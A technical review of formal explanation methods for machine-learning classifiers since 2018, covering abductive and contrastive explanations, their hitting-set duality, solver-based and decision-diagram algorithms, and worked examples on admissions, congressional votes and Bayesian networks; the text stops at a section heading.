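# Formal Explanation Research since 2018: Logic-Based Methods for Explaining Machine-Learning Models

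## What a formal explanation is

Formal explanation research is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, which studies why machine-learning models give their outputs. Formal explanation researchers define an explanation as a mathematical statement about the model, and they compute explanations with methods that prove the statement true. Two groups began the work independently. At the University of California, Los Angeles, Shih, Choi and Darwiche explained models built from probabilities in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva, working in Lisbon and at the software company VMware, published a method for neural networks in 2019. The two groups' definitions of an explanation turned out to be equivalent. Researchers still use the definition, and *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over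 Finite Traces* (2026) extends it to temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events.

### Classifiers and the explainers people already use

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Each input consists of one value for each feature in a fixed list, and each feature has a set of possible values. The feature space is the set of all combinations of those values, whether or not they occur in reality. An instance is one input together with the class that the classifier gives it.

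Shih and colleagues use a university's admissions decisions as their running example. Each applicant has four yes-or-no features: prior work experience (W), applying for the first time (F), a passed entrance exam (E) and good grades (G). The feature space therefore holds sixteen possible applicants. The original classifier computes a probability for each of them, but its decisions come down to one rule:

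admit = (W and G) or (W and F and E) or (F and E and G)

The university admits six of the sixteen. Take the applicant who has all four features, and who gets in. Why?

Most people who ask such a question about a real model use LIME, SHAP or Anchors. LIME generates inputs close to the instance and fits a simpler model to the original model's outputs on them. SHAP assigns each feature a share of the credit for the output by approximating its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. Anchors looks for a set of feature values under which the class very probably stays the same, whatever values the other features take. Much of the appeal of these tools is that they can treat the model as a black box. However, they all rely on samples of the model's behaviour, so an input that was never sampled can contradict the result.

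Anchors comes closest to a guarantee. *Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, describes "high-probability guarantees", and the probability depends on the distribution from which the samples come. Suppose all sixteen applicants are equally likely. Four have both work experience and a passed exam, and the university admits three of those four. With a threshold of 75 per cent, {W, E} would qualify as an anchor, although the university rejects the applicant who has only W and E. A higher threshold makes such exceptions rarer but does not rule them out.

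The importance of guarantees is disputed. Marques-Silva (2022), a founder of the formal approach, claims in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that explanations without guarantees are useless in practice, because the same explanation can fit two different predictions. That claim is too sweeping. A rule that holds for 99 in 100 realistic university applicants is worth knowing, even though it is a poor basis for telling the hundredth why the university rejected her.

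### Abductive explanations

In the formal approach, an explanation must guarantee the prediction, not just make it very probable. A sufficient set, also called a weak abductive explanation, is a set of features that, when fixed at the instance's values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

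To write this as a formula, number the features 1 to m, let D₁, …, Dₘ be their sets of values, and let D = D₁ × … × Dₘ be the feature space. The classifier is a function κ that maps every point of D to a class. The instance consists of the point v = (v₁, …, vₘ) and its class c = κ(v). A set of features A is sufficient if

∀x ∈ D: [xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ A] → κ(x) = c

A set of features A is sufficient if every point of the feature space that agrees with the instance on A gets the same class as the instance. A is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and removing any single feature makes it insufficient. Checking single removals is enough to rule out all smaller subsets of A, because adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. If any smaller subset were sufficient, some subset missing only one feature would be too.

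In the admissions example no feature ever counts against an applicant. To test a set, one can therefore fix its features at "yes", set all the others to "no", which is the worst case, and look at the decision. No single feature gets an applicant in. Of the six pairs, only {W, G} does. Among the sets of three, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G} suffice and contain no smaller sufficient set; {W, F, G} and {W, E, G} also suffice, but each contains {W, G} and so has a feature to spare. The applicant with all four features thus has exactly three abductive explanations:

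- {W, G}
- {W, F, E}
- {F, E, G}

Each explanation is a complete answer to why she got in. They differ in length because the definition requires only that nothing can be dropped from the set, not that the set be the shortest possible. They also explain only her admission. For example, an applicant with only work experience and good grades has one explanation, {W, G}.

The guarantee covers the whole feature space, including combinations of values that no real person would have. This makes the guarantee strong but can also make explanations longer than a reader would think necessary, since a feature may have to stay in the set only to rule out an impossible input.

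### Contrastive explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about what secured the decision than about what could have altered it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, added a definition for this second question. A contrastive explanation is a smallest-by-inclusion set of features whose values can be changed so that the prediction changes, while all other features keep their values. Leaving aside the demand that the set be smallest, a set B qualifies if

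∃x ∈ D: [xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ B] and κ(x) ≠ c

Researchers call such a set a weak contrastive explanation. It is a contrastive explanation if removing any one feature would stop it from qualifying. The condition now uses "there exists" instead of "for all", so a single point with a different class is enough to satisfy it.

The applicant with all four features can lose any one of them without changing the outcome. If she loses W, she still has F, E and G; if she loses G, she still has W, F and E; if she loses only F or only E, she still has W and G. If she loses two, the outcome depends on which two.

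| Features lost | Features left | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| W, F | E, G | reject |
| W, E | F, G | reject |
| W, G | F, E | reject |
| F, E | W, G | admit |
| F, G | W, E | reject |
| E, G | W, F | reject |

Five pairs change the decision: {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G} and {E, G}. These are the only contrastive explanations, because every larger set contains at least one of them and so is not minimal.

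A contrastive explanation identifies features through which the prediction can change, but when a feature has more than two possible values, it does not guarantee that every change to that feature will change the prediction. A yes-or-no feature can change in only one way, so the problem does not arise there. Marques-Silva illustrates this with a textbook classifier that decides whether an animal is a dolphin by going through a list of rules: if it has gills, no; otherwise, if it has many teeth, yes; otherwise, if its length is 4, no; otherwise, yes. An animal of length 5 with a beak, few teeth and no gills is classified as a dolphin. The set containing only length is a contrastive explanation because changing the length to 4 changes the prediction, even though changing it to 3 does not.

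Many writers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably, but Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, argue for distinguishing the two. Their counterfactual explanation gives new values for some features and lists others that must stay unchanged. It guarantees that every input meeting both conditions gets a different class. In the dolphin example, one such explanation is that an animal with length 4 and few teeth is classified as "no", whatever its gills and beak.

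Shih and colleagues used the term "PI-explanation" for what this report calls an abductive explanation, and Darwiche later used "sufficient reason". Contrastive explanations are also called "necessary reasons".

### Why each family determines the other

A minimal hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection, and no element can be removed without losing this property. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The table lists the shared features for the admissions example.

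| | {W, F} | {W, E} | {W, G} | {F, G} | {E, G} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {W, G} | W | W | W, G | G | G |
| {W, F, E} | W, F | W, E | W | F | E |
| {F, E, G} | F | E | G | F, G | E, G |

No cell in the table is empty, so every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. We still have to check that each list is complete and contains only minimal explanations.

In the five pairs, W is paired with each of the other three features, so a hitting set without W must contain F, E and G. G is also paired with each of the other three, so a hitting set without G must contain W, F and E. Any other hitting set contains both W and G, which together hit all five pairs. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {F, E, G}, {W, F, E} and {W, G}, which are the three abductive explanations.

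No single feature occurs in all three of those sets, so hitting them all takes at least two features. One must be W or G, to hit {W, G}. W also hits {W, F, E}, and adding F, E or G hits {F, E, G}, which gives {W, F}, {W, E} and {W, G}. G also hits {F, E, G}, and adding W, F or E hits {W, F, E}, which gives {W, G} again, along with {F, G} and {E, G}. These five sets are the contrastive explanations.

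The general reason is that fixing the features in a set A at the instance's values and letting the rest vary has exactly one of two outcomes. Either every resulting input keeps the class, and A is sufficient, or some input has a different class, and the features outside A form a weak contrastive explanation. A sufficient set A must share a feature with every contrastive explanation B, because otherwise all of B would lie outside A and the prediction could change while A stayed fixed. Conversely, if A shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, then the features outside A contain none of them, so changing those features cannot change the prediction and A is sufficient. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the smallest sufficient sets are the smallest of these hitting sets. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the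 smallest contrastive explanations are the smallest hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

This argument holds for any model κ, whether a four-line rule or a neural network, provided that someone can answer the question about sufficiency. It follows that a feature occurs in at least one abductive explanation if and only if it occurs in at least one contrastive explanation. The field calls such a feature relevant. All four features are relevant for the admitted applicant, but only gills and length are relevant for the dolphin. The duality is also useful in practice, because each explanation of one kind narrows down the possible explanations of the other kind. Ignatiev and colleagues used this duality to build what they describe as the first algorithm for listing all abductive explanations.

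### Diagnosis, prime implicants and abduction

Their proof takes one sentence because most of the work had been done more than thirty years earlier. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) wanted to find the faulty components of a device from a description of how it should behave. He called a set of components a conflict set if the observed behaviour shows that they cannot all be working. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure, with all other components working, is consistent with the observed behaviour. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

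Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but the physical circuit outputs 1 and 0. Gates X₁ and X₂ produce the sum digit, which is wrong, so they cannot both be working correctly. The carry is also wrong, so by a similar argument X₁, A₂ and O₁ cannot all be working correctly. The three diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, A₂, O₁}, which are {X₁}, {X₂, A₂} and {X₂, O₁}.

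Diagnosis becomes explanation if "this component works" is read as "this feature keeps its value" and the observation is that the prediction is something other than c. If every feature keeps its value, the observation is impossible. A minimal conflict set is then an abductive explanation, and a diagnosis is a contrastive one. Reiter notes that Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams reached the same characterisation independently, though without formal definitions. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that Reiter's algorithm, as he described it, can miss some diagnoses, and published a corrected version. This flaw doesn't affect the explanation duality, which needs only Reiter's theorem.

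Abductive explanations are also related to an older concept from Boolean logic, the prime implicant. An implicant of a formula is a combination of values that makes the formula true whatever the remaining variables are, and it is prime if no value can be dropped from it. The three bracketed combinations in the admissions rule are its prime implicants. The abductive explanations of an admission are the prime implicants that match the applicant, hence the "PI" in PI-explanation. The explanations of a rejection are the matching prime implicants of the rule's negation. For the applicant who has none of the four features, Shih and colleagues list the same five pairs as above. For example, lacking both W and F is enough for a rejection.

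The name "abductive" comes from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who described abduction as reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. In the logical version, a set of hypotheses must be consistent with a background theory and, together with it, entail the observation. Labbaf and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the new explanations should be called abductive. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) answers that they fit the logical definition if the theory is the model, the hypotheses are "feature i keeps its value", and the observation is that the prediction stays the same. This settles the question formally, but the word now means less than it did for Peirce, whose reasoner guesses at something unknown. Here every hypothesis is a known fact about the instance, so the consistency condition is met automatically.

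### Solvers and the difficulty of the questions

A table can list all sixteen applicants, but thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion possible inputs, so checking whether a set of features is sufficient requires another method. Researchers usually use a solver, a program that decides whether constraints can all hold at once. It either returns values that satisfy them or proves that no such values exist.

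To test a set of features, one gives the solver a logical description of the model, the instance's values for that set, and the demand that the prediction be different. For the admissions rule, "rejected" amounts to three constraints:

- not W, or not G
- not W, or not F, or not E
- not F, or not E, or not G

To test whether {W, E} is sufficient, we add W and E as constraints. The first line then forces G to be "no", and the second forces F to be "no". The third line holds, so the solver returns an applicant with only W and E, whom the university rejects. This applicant is a counterexample, so {W, E} is not sufficient. If we add W and G instead, the first line cannot hold, so no rejected applicant has both and {W, G} is sufficient.

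SAT solvers work on Boolean formulas like these. Marques-Silva, who in the 1990s helped invent the technique that modern SAT solvers use, reports that they routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. SMT and MILP solvers also handle arithmetic, which is needed for the weights of a neural network. MaxSAT solvers look for the values that satisfy the most constraints, or the most valuable ones.

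Complexity theory sorts such questions by how hard they are in the worst case. Assume a classifier that computes each single prediction quickly.

- **NP** contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Whether a change to certain features can alter the prediction is one, since a single altered input proves it.
- **coNP** contains the questions for which a "no" has such a proof. Whether a set is sufficient is one, since a single counterexample refutes it.
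- **D^p** contains the questions that ask for a "yes" to one question from NP and to one from coNP. Whether a set is an abductive explanation has this form: the set must be sufficient, and there must be a counterexample for each feature one might drop.
- **The second level of the polynomial hierarchy** contains the questions that put a "for all" behind a "there exists", or the reverse. Whether there is any sufficient set of at most five features is an example.

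Researchers settle for explanations from which no feature can be dropped, rather than the shortest ones, because they are easier to find. An algorithm can find one by trying to remove each feature in turn, with one solver call per feature. Finding the shortest requires searching among all possible sets of features, and checking each set is itself a hard problem.

These classes describe the worst case, and Marques-Silva objects to calling such problems intractable when solvers solve very large ones every day. Results since 2018 support him for many kinds of model. Neural networks are the main exception. In 2026 he acknowledged that he saw "no observable improvements" in computing their abductive explanations over the whole feature space since the first experiments in 2019.

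## Bayesian network classifiers turned into decision diagrams, 2018

Shih and colleagues translated the whole classifier once into a decision diagram, a graph that tests features in a fixed order and ends in a class, and then worked out explanations on the diagram instead of putting each question to a solver. This translation, called compilation, can be slow, but afterwards a computer can answer many questions in time proportional to the size of the diagram. In *Explaining Classifiers*, Shih (2019) describes a trade-off between leaving the classifier as it is and doing the computation for every explanation, translating it into a formula for a SAT solver, and doing most of the computation at the start to get a diagram.

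### From a probability to a yes or no

A Bayesian network consists of a graph, whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, and tables of probabilities. It becomes a classifier when one variable is chosen as the class, others are chosen as features, and a threshold is set. The classifier outputs "yes" if the probability of the class, given the features, reaches the threshold. In the simplest kind, naive Bayes, arrows run only from the class to each feature, so the features are independent of one another once the class is known.

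The admissions classifier is naive Bayes. Before it knows anything about an applicant, the probability of admission is 0.30, and the threshold is 0.50. Each feature has two error rates. For work experience, 10 per cent of applicants in the "reject" class have it (false positives), and 4 per cent of those in the "admit" class lack it (false negatives). These rates determine the factors by which the feature multiplies the odds of admission.

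| Feature | False positive rate | False negative rate | Factor if "yes" | Factor if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience (W) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 9.6 | 0.044 |
| First application (F) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.375 |
| Entrance exam (E) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 2.67 | 0.706 |
| Good grades (G) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 8.82 | 0.034 |

The odds of admission start at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. For the applicant who has only work experience and a passed exam, they become 0.43 × 9.6 × 0.375 × 2.67 × 0.034, or about 0.14. This is a probability of 12 per cent, so the university rejects her. If she were also applying for the first time, the factor 0.375 would become 3.5, the probability would rise to 56 per cent, and the university would admit her.

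An applicant with all four features is also admitted, with a probability of 99.7 per cent. The threshold discards the difference between these two admissions, and Shih and colleagues explain only the resulting yes/no function of the features. Their explanations therefore don't show how close a decision was, but they stay correct for every other set of probabilities that leads to the same decisions. There can be many such sets. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2003), Chan and Darwiche describe a classifier that combines three pregnancy tests and has a 90 per cent threshold for answering "yes". Its prior probability of pregnancy is 87 per cent, but any prior from 68.4 to just under 97 per cent would give the same answer for every combination of test results.

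### Building the diagram

Chan and Darwiche used this slack to compile naive Bayes classifiers. Observing a feature leaves a smaller naive Bayes classifier, with new starting odds and the same factors for the remaining features. If the same features have been observed for two applicants, their smaller classifiers differ only in the starting odds. When those odds are close enough, the two classifiers make the same decision for any values of the remaining features, so the compiler can merge them.

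Suppose the diagram tests W first, then G, F and E. After two tests there are four cases:

| W | G | Odds so far | What remains to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 36.3 | nothing: admit |
| yes | no | 0.139 | admit if F and E |
| no | yes | 0.168 | admit if F and E |
| no | no | 0.0006 | nothing: reject |

In the second and third cases the odds differ but the remaining rule is the same. If F and E are both "yes", they multiply the odds by 9.33. The next best combination multiplies them by 2.47. Any starting odds from 0.107 up to 0.405 therefore exceed the threshold only if both features are "yes". Chan and Darwiche call such a range an equivalence interval. The odds in both cases fall inside it, so both cases lead to the same node, which tests F. The finished diagram has five tests: one of W, two of G, one of F and one of E. A full tree would need fifteen. The number of tests depends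 on their order, and the order W, F, E, G takes six.

The compiler works out these intervals from the bottom of the diagram upwards, so it does not have to try every combination. A value of the odds belongs to a node's interval if, for each possible answer, multiplying it by that answer's factor gives a value in the interval of the node that answer leads to.

Two limits keep the diagram small for a classifier with n features that each take at most b values. After k tests there are at most bᵏ different partial inputs, so there are at most bᵏ nodes. The remaining n − k features have at most bⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations of values. As the starting odds rise from zero, these combinations switch from "reject" to "admit" in a fixed order, so at most bⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 different classifiers can arise. The first limit is low near the top of the diagram and the second is low near the bottom, so together they give a diagram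 with on the order of b^(n/2) nodes, although there are up to bⁿ inputs.

With thirty yes/no features, this comes to at most 98,317 nodes for about a billion possible inputs. Diagrams for real classifiers are often far smaller than the bound. Chan and Darwiche's diagram for a mushroom classifier with 22 features and about 10¹⁴ possible inputs had 43,638 nodes, while the bound was about 100 million. They estimated that the method could handle up to fifty features.

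Shih and colleagues extended the compilation method to latent-tree classifiers, in which the class is the root of a tree, the features are the leaves, and hidden variables lie in between. Features under the same hidden variable can depend on each other even when the class is known, so one number no longer summarizes a partial input after every test. One number is enough again once the compiler has tested all the features under a branch, because that branch then only changes the starting odds for the rest. The compiler therefore expands one branch in full, merges what it can, and goes on to the next.

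The bound rises from b^(n/2) for naive Bayes to b^(3n/4) for latent trees. After the compiler has processed i features, merging leaves no more nodes than the smaller of bⁱ and about bⁿ⁻ⁱ. The compiler then picks a branch that holds at most half of the remaining n − i features, and expanding it multiplies the number of nodes by at most b^((n−i)/2). The product of these two bounds peaks halfway through the features, when b^(n/2) nodes are multiplied by b^(n/4). For forty yes/no features, the bound is around a million nodes for naive Bayes and around a billion for latent trees.

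A much better guarantee is unlikely even for naive Bayes, because Shih and colleagues proved that compiling it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method would also solve every problem in NP quickly. Their proof uses the number-partitioning problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They build a naive Bayes classifier with one feature per number in the list. A "yes" for a feature adds its number to the logarithm of the odds, and a "no" subtracts it. The prior is even, and the classifier outputs "yes" only if the total is above zero.

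For the list 1, 2, 3, flipping all three answers reverses the sign of the total, so the eight inputs form pairs with opposite totals. If no total were zero, exactly four inputs would be positive. But 1 + 2 − 3 and its mirror image are both zero, so only three are positive. In general, a list can be split into two parts with equal sums exactly when fewer than half the inputs are positive. Counting the positive inputs is quick on a decision diagram, so a fast compiler would give a fast way to solve number partitioning, which is NP-complete. This result applies to compiling the classifier, not to explaining a single decision. Marques-Silva points out that fast methods can find an abductive explanation for naive Bayes without a diagram.

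### Two kinds of explanation for a congressman

Besides the abductive explanation, Shih and colleagues proposed the minimum-cardinality explanation. For an admitted applicant, this is a smallest group of her "yes" features that would still get her in if all her other features were "no". The applicant with all four features has only one, {W, G}, because her other two abductive explanations are larger. For a rejected applicant, "yes" and "no" are swapped. A student who has only good grades has two minimum-cardinality explanations, one because the university would reject her even if she had also passed the exam, and the other because it would reject her even if she were also applying for the first time.

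A minimum-cardinality explanation sets the other features to one particular value, whereas an abductive explanation lets them take any value. This difference hardly matters for the admissions classifier, which is monotone because no feature counts against an applicant. For monotone classifiers, the minimum-cardinality explanations are the same as the shortest abductive ones. Minimum-cardinality explanations are also faster to compute, taking time linear in the size of the diagram, which is not guaranteed for abductive explanations.

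The difference becomes large in the main case study, which uses sixteen votes in the US House of Representatives. A naive Bayes classifier used these votes to predict whether a member was a Republican or a Democrat, with 91.0 per cent accuracy. It compiled into a diagram of 630 nodes. Shih and colleagues took one congressman who had voted on all sixteen issues and whom the classifier correctly labelled a Republican. He voted "yes" on seven. In one of his five minimum-cardinality explanations, three of those "yes" votes were enough for the Republican label: those for a freeze on physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and a crime bill.

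His shortest abductive explanations have nine votes. One contains the same three "yes" votes and a fourth, on the right to sue under the Superfund law. It also contains five "no" votes: on the budget resolution, a ban on anti-satellite tests, aid to the Nicaraguan Contras, the MX missile and duty-free exports. This classifier is not monotone, so a "no" vote can also count towards the Republican label. The three-vote explanation looks short because it assumes thirteen "no" votes without listing them, and some of those votes help guarantee the result. The nine-vote explanation better explains why the classifier labelled him a Republican.

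In all, the congressman's decision has 30 abductive explanations, two of them with nine votes. Across all 65,536 possible voting records there are 506:

| Votes in the explanation | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of explanations | 35 | 308 | 143 | 19 | 1 |

Each explanation needs more than half of the votes, so a reader who wants to know why this simple classifier reached a decision must take in at least nine facts. There are also other explanations that are just as valid.

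Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, cast some doubt on these counts by pointing out that the 2018 method derives from algorithms for covers. A cover is a set of prime implicants that together are equivalent to the formula, and it can leave others out. Their example is "(X and Z) or (Y and not Z)", which has a third, redundant prime implicant, "X and Y". However, the procedure that Shih and colleagues published finds all three here, so the 30 and the 506 may well be complete.

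### The complete reason

The number of abductive explanations for a decision can grow exponentially with the number of features, so listing them can become impractical. Darwiche and Hirth therefore defined the complete reason for a decision, a formula that joins all its abductive explanations with "or". The formula's prime implicants are exactly those explanations, and it can be compact even when there are many of them.

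The method works from the diagram in two steps. Each node that tests a feature X represents the formula "(X and μ) or (not X and ν)", where μ and ν are the formulas for the two branches. The first step adds a third option, "μ and ν", because X makes no difference when both branches lead to "yes". The second step deletes every condition that the instance does not meet.

Take again the applicant with all four features, and the node at the top of the admissions diagram. If W is "yes", what remains is "G or (F and E)". If W is "no", it is "F and E and G". The added option is that both hold, which comes down to "F and E and G". Deleting "not W" removes the second branch, and the result is:

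(W and (G or (F and E))) or (F and E and G)

This contains all three of her abductive explanations. Without the first step, the deletion would have lost {F, E, G}. Both steps take time linear in the size of the diagram, however many explanations there are.

Darwiche and Hirth use complete reasons to look for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could alter it, and they prove that this is so exactly when every abductive explanation contains a protected feature. In one of their examples, the admissions classifier has a fifth feature, R, for a rich hometown. An applicant named Scott passed the exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown, and has applied before. He gets in, with four abductive explanations, in which "not F" means that he has applied before:

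- {E, G, R}
- {E, W, R}
- {E, not F, R}
- {G, W, R}

Every explanation of Scott's admission contains R, his rich hometown, so the decision is biased, and the university would have rejected him without it. Another applicant, Robin, differs from Scott only in applying for the first time. Two of Robin's five explanations, {E, F, G} and {E, F, W}, do not contain R, so that decision is unbiased. The other three do contain R, which proves that the classifier makes a biased decision about at least one other applicant. A computer can use the complete reason to test a decision for bias in linear time, without listing the explanations. The test detects only direct use of a protected feature, so a classifier that relied on something closely correlated with a rich hometown would pass.

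Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, connected the complete reason to contrastive explanations. An applicant with the same features as Scott has this complete reason:

R and (E or G) and (E or W) and (not F or G or W)

Each of the four parts is a prime implicate, a minimal "or" condition that follows from the formula. Darwiche and Ji call these necessary reasons and proved that they correspond to the contrastive explanations. In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth had used "necessary reason" to mean an abductive explanation that is the only one a decision has. To get Scott rejected, one has to make one of the parts false by taking away R, both E and G, or both E and W, or by changing F, G and W together. The complete reason thus contains both families of explanations, and the hitting-set duality between them corresponds to the difference between writing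 the formula with "or" on the outside and with "and" on the outside.

Darwiche and Ji can list the shortest necessary reasons in time polynomial in the number of results when the complete reason has the form they study. But finding even one shortest abductive explanation remains hard.

### Many classes and OR-decomposable circuits

A classifier with more than two classes needs more than one yes/no function. Darwiche and Ji give each class a class formula, which is true for exactly the inputs that belong to the class. They then define the complete reason through an operation on formulas. Let Δ be the class formula, let X be a feature whose value in the instance is xᵢ, and write Δ|xⱼ for Δ with X set to xⱼ. The operation is:

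∀xᵢ·Δ = (Δ|xᵢ) ∧ ⋀_{j≠i} (xᵢ ∨ Δ|xⱼ)

For an input in which X has the value xᵢ, the new formula is true if Δ is true. For any other input, it is true only if Δ would hold for every value of X. The new formula can therefore depend on X only through the value X has in the instance. Applying the operation once for each feature gives the complete reason.

On an arbitrary formula this can be expensive, because the operation does not always pass through an "or" to the parts inside it. It does if the parts have no features in common. A circuit in which this is true of every "or" is called OR-decomposable, and one pass through such a circuit gives the complete reason. The admissions rule has a form of this kind:

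admit = (W or F) and (W or E) and (W or G) and (F or G) and (E or G)

For an applicant with only work experience and good grades, we delete F and E wherever they occur. This leaves W and W and (W or G) and G and G, which simplifies to "W and G", her only abductive explanation. Darwiche and Hirth's extra step is no longer necessary.

The remaining problem was to obtain such circuits for Bayesian networks of any shape. Darwiche explains in *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) that the work went from naive Bayes to trees and then to general networks because the test for whether two smaller classifiers are equivalent depends on the network's structure. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extended the work to general networks. Its algorithm looks for a hidden variable that separates the features already observed from those not yet observed,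 so that the first group provides information about the second only through that variable. The algorithm can merge smaller classifiers at these points. However, it works only for two classes and is slow on large networks.

Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, removed the restriction to two classes and most of the delay. They start from a jointree, a standard tool for computing probabilities in a Bayesian network, which groups the variables into overlapping clusters and arranges the clusters in a tree. Two neighbouring clusters share a set of variables called the separator. Once the values of the separator variables are known, the variables on one side of the link carry no further information about those on the other. Zhang and Darwiche keep a connected part of this tree that contains the class and all the features, and call it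 the feature tree.

The algorithm moves through the feature tree and fills in features as it goes. At a link whose separator contains neither the class nor a feature, it checks whether the features filled in so far already settle the matter. Let u be their values, v the values of the features beyond the link, and s a combination of values of the separator. For two classes yᵢ and yⱼ, the difference in probability is

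P(yᵢ, u, v) − P(yⱼ, u, v) = Σₛ [P(yᵢ, u, s) − P(yⱼ, u, s)] · P(v | s)

The terms P(v | s) are never negative, so the signs of the bracketed differences can be enough to compare two classes. Suppose the separator is one yes/no variable, and class yᵢ leads yⱼ by 0.02 if that variable is "yes" and by 0.05 if it is "no". Then yᵢ stays ahead of yⱼ whatever the remaining features are. If yᵢ leads every other class in this way, the input belongs to yᵢ. If some other class ties with or leads yᵢ for every value of the separator, yᵢ is ruled out. In both cases the algorithm can skip all combinations of the remaining features. If the signs are mixed, it has to go further down the tree.

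The algorithm first builds a circuit for the inputs that do not belong to a class. In that circuit, the parts of every "and" share no features. Negating the circuit turns each "and" into an "or", which gives an OR-decomposable circuit for the class.

Zhang and Darwiche compared their program with that of 2019 on 554 problems from five networks, with a limit of four hours for each. The new program finished 492 of them and the old one 166. They also repeated the four problems that the 2019 paper reports for Andes, a network of 223 variables, with 22 yes/no features:

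| Class variable | Time, 2019 algorithm | Time, 2026 algorithm | Nodes, 2019 | Nodes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 s | 12 s | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 24,374 s | 30 s | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 s | 1,936 s | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 27,495 s | 262 s | 2,107 | 1,725 |

The speed-up ranges from about 14 times to almost 1,000. The old algorithm also produced small diagrams, but it took more than three hours to produce one with 47 nodes. It spent most of its time searching, and the sign test shortens that search.

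All 554 problems have two classes, because the old program cannot handle more. Zhang and Darwiche illustrate the case of many classes with a small medical network with three types of disease and only eighteen possible inputs. A patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate gets the diagnosis "type 2". The complete reason is that her blood pressure is high and either her heart rate is normal or her scan is positive. To explain why the diagnosis was not type 0 in particular, they treat "not type 0" as a class of its own and compute its necessary reasons. According to one of these, the diagnosis would have been type 0 if her heart rate had been low and her blood pressure not high. The method works for several classes in this example, but no one has yet measured how long it takes on large networks of this kind.

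The size of the classifiers is still limited. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with a width that depends on both the number of features and how densely the network is connected. For Andes with 22 features, this width averages 27.7, compared with 40 for trying every input. If every variable has two values, the worst-case running time is about 5,000 times shorter, but it still doubles with each further unit of width. A densely connected network is a problem even with few features, since computing a single probability with a jointree takes time exponential in the size of the largest cluster. The two networks with the most possible features have 60 and 117, and Zhang and Darwiche used no more than 30 at a time.

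## Neural networks explained with constraint solvers, 2019

A decision diagram can be exponentially larger than the classifier it comes from, and the methods for building one depend on the structure of Bayesian networks. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) raised both objections in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2019, and used no diagram. Instead, they encoded the model as a set of constraints and ran a series of yes/no queries about one instance through a solver.

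The constraint description of a neural network is small, with about five constraints for each hidden unit and a few more for the inputs and outputs. Features can also take real values, so the feature space may be infinite. The solver has to start again for every instance, but the same method works for any model that can be written as constraints, and neural networks were the first test.

### The deletion algorithm

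The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value, which guarantees the prediction. It then frees one feature, allowing it to take any value, and uses the solver to check whether the prediction can change. If the prediction can change, the algorithm fixes the feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free. The algorithm repeats this step for each remaining feature. The features still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation.

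Take again the university applicant who has all four features. In the order W, F, E, G, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Rejected applicant the solver finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | F, E, G | none | W stays free |
| F | E, G | one with only E and G | fix F again |
| E | F, G | one with only F and G | fix E again |
| G | F, E | one with only F and E | fix G again |

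The explanation is {F, E, G}. The order F, E, W, G gives a different one:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Rejected applicant the solver finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | W, E, G | none | F stays free |
| E | W, G | none | E stays free |
| W | G | one with only G | fix W again |
| G | W | one with only W | fix G again |

This time the explanation is {W, G}. For this applicant, the explanation depends only on which feature comes first in the order. Starting with W gives {F, E, G}, starting with G gives {W, F, E}, and starting with F or E gives {W, G}. Half of the 24 possible orders therefore give the two-feature explanation.

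The algorithm needs only one pass over the features, because if freeing a feature lets the prediction change, it will still do so after the algorithm has freed others. Marques-Silva traces the algorithm to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and notes that some authors see it in nineteenth-century work. The algorithm can also start from any smaller set of features known to be sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest using this to check the output of a heuristic explainer such as Anchors and to remove any superfluous features.

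### Finding a smallest explanation

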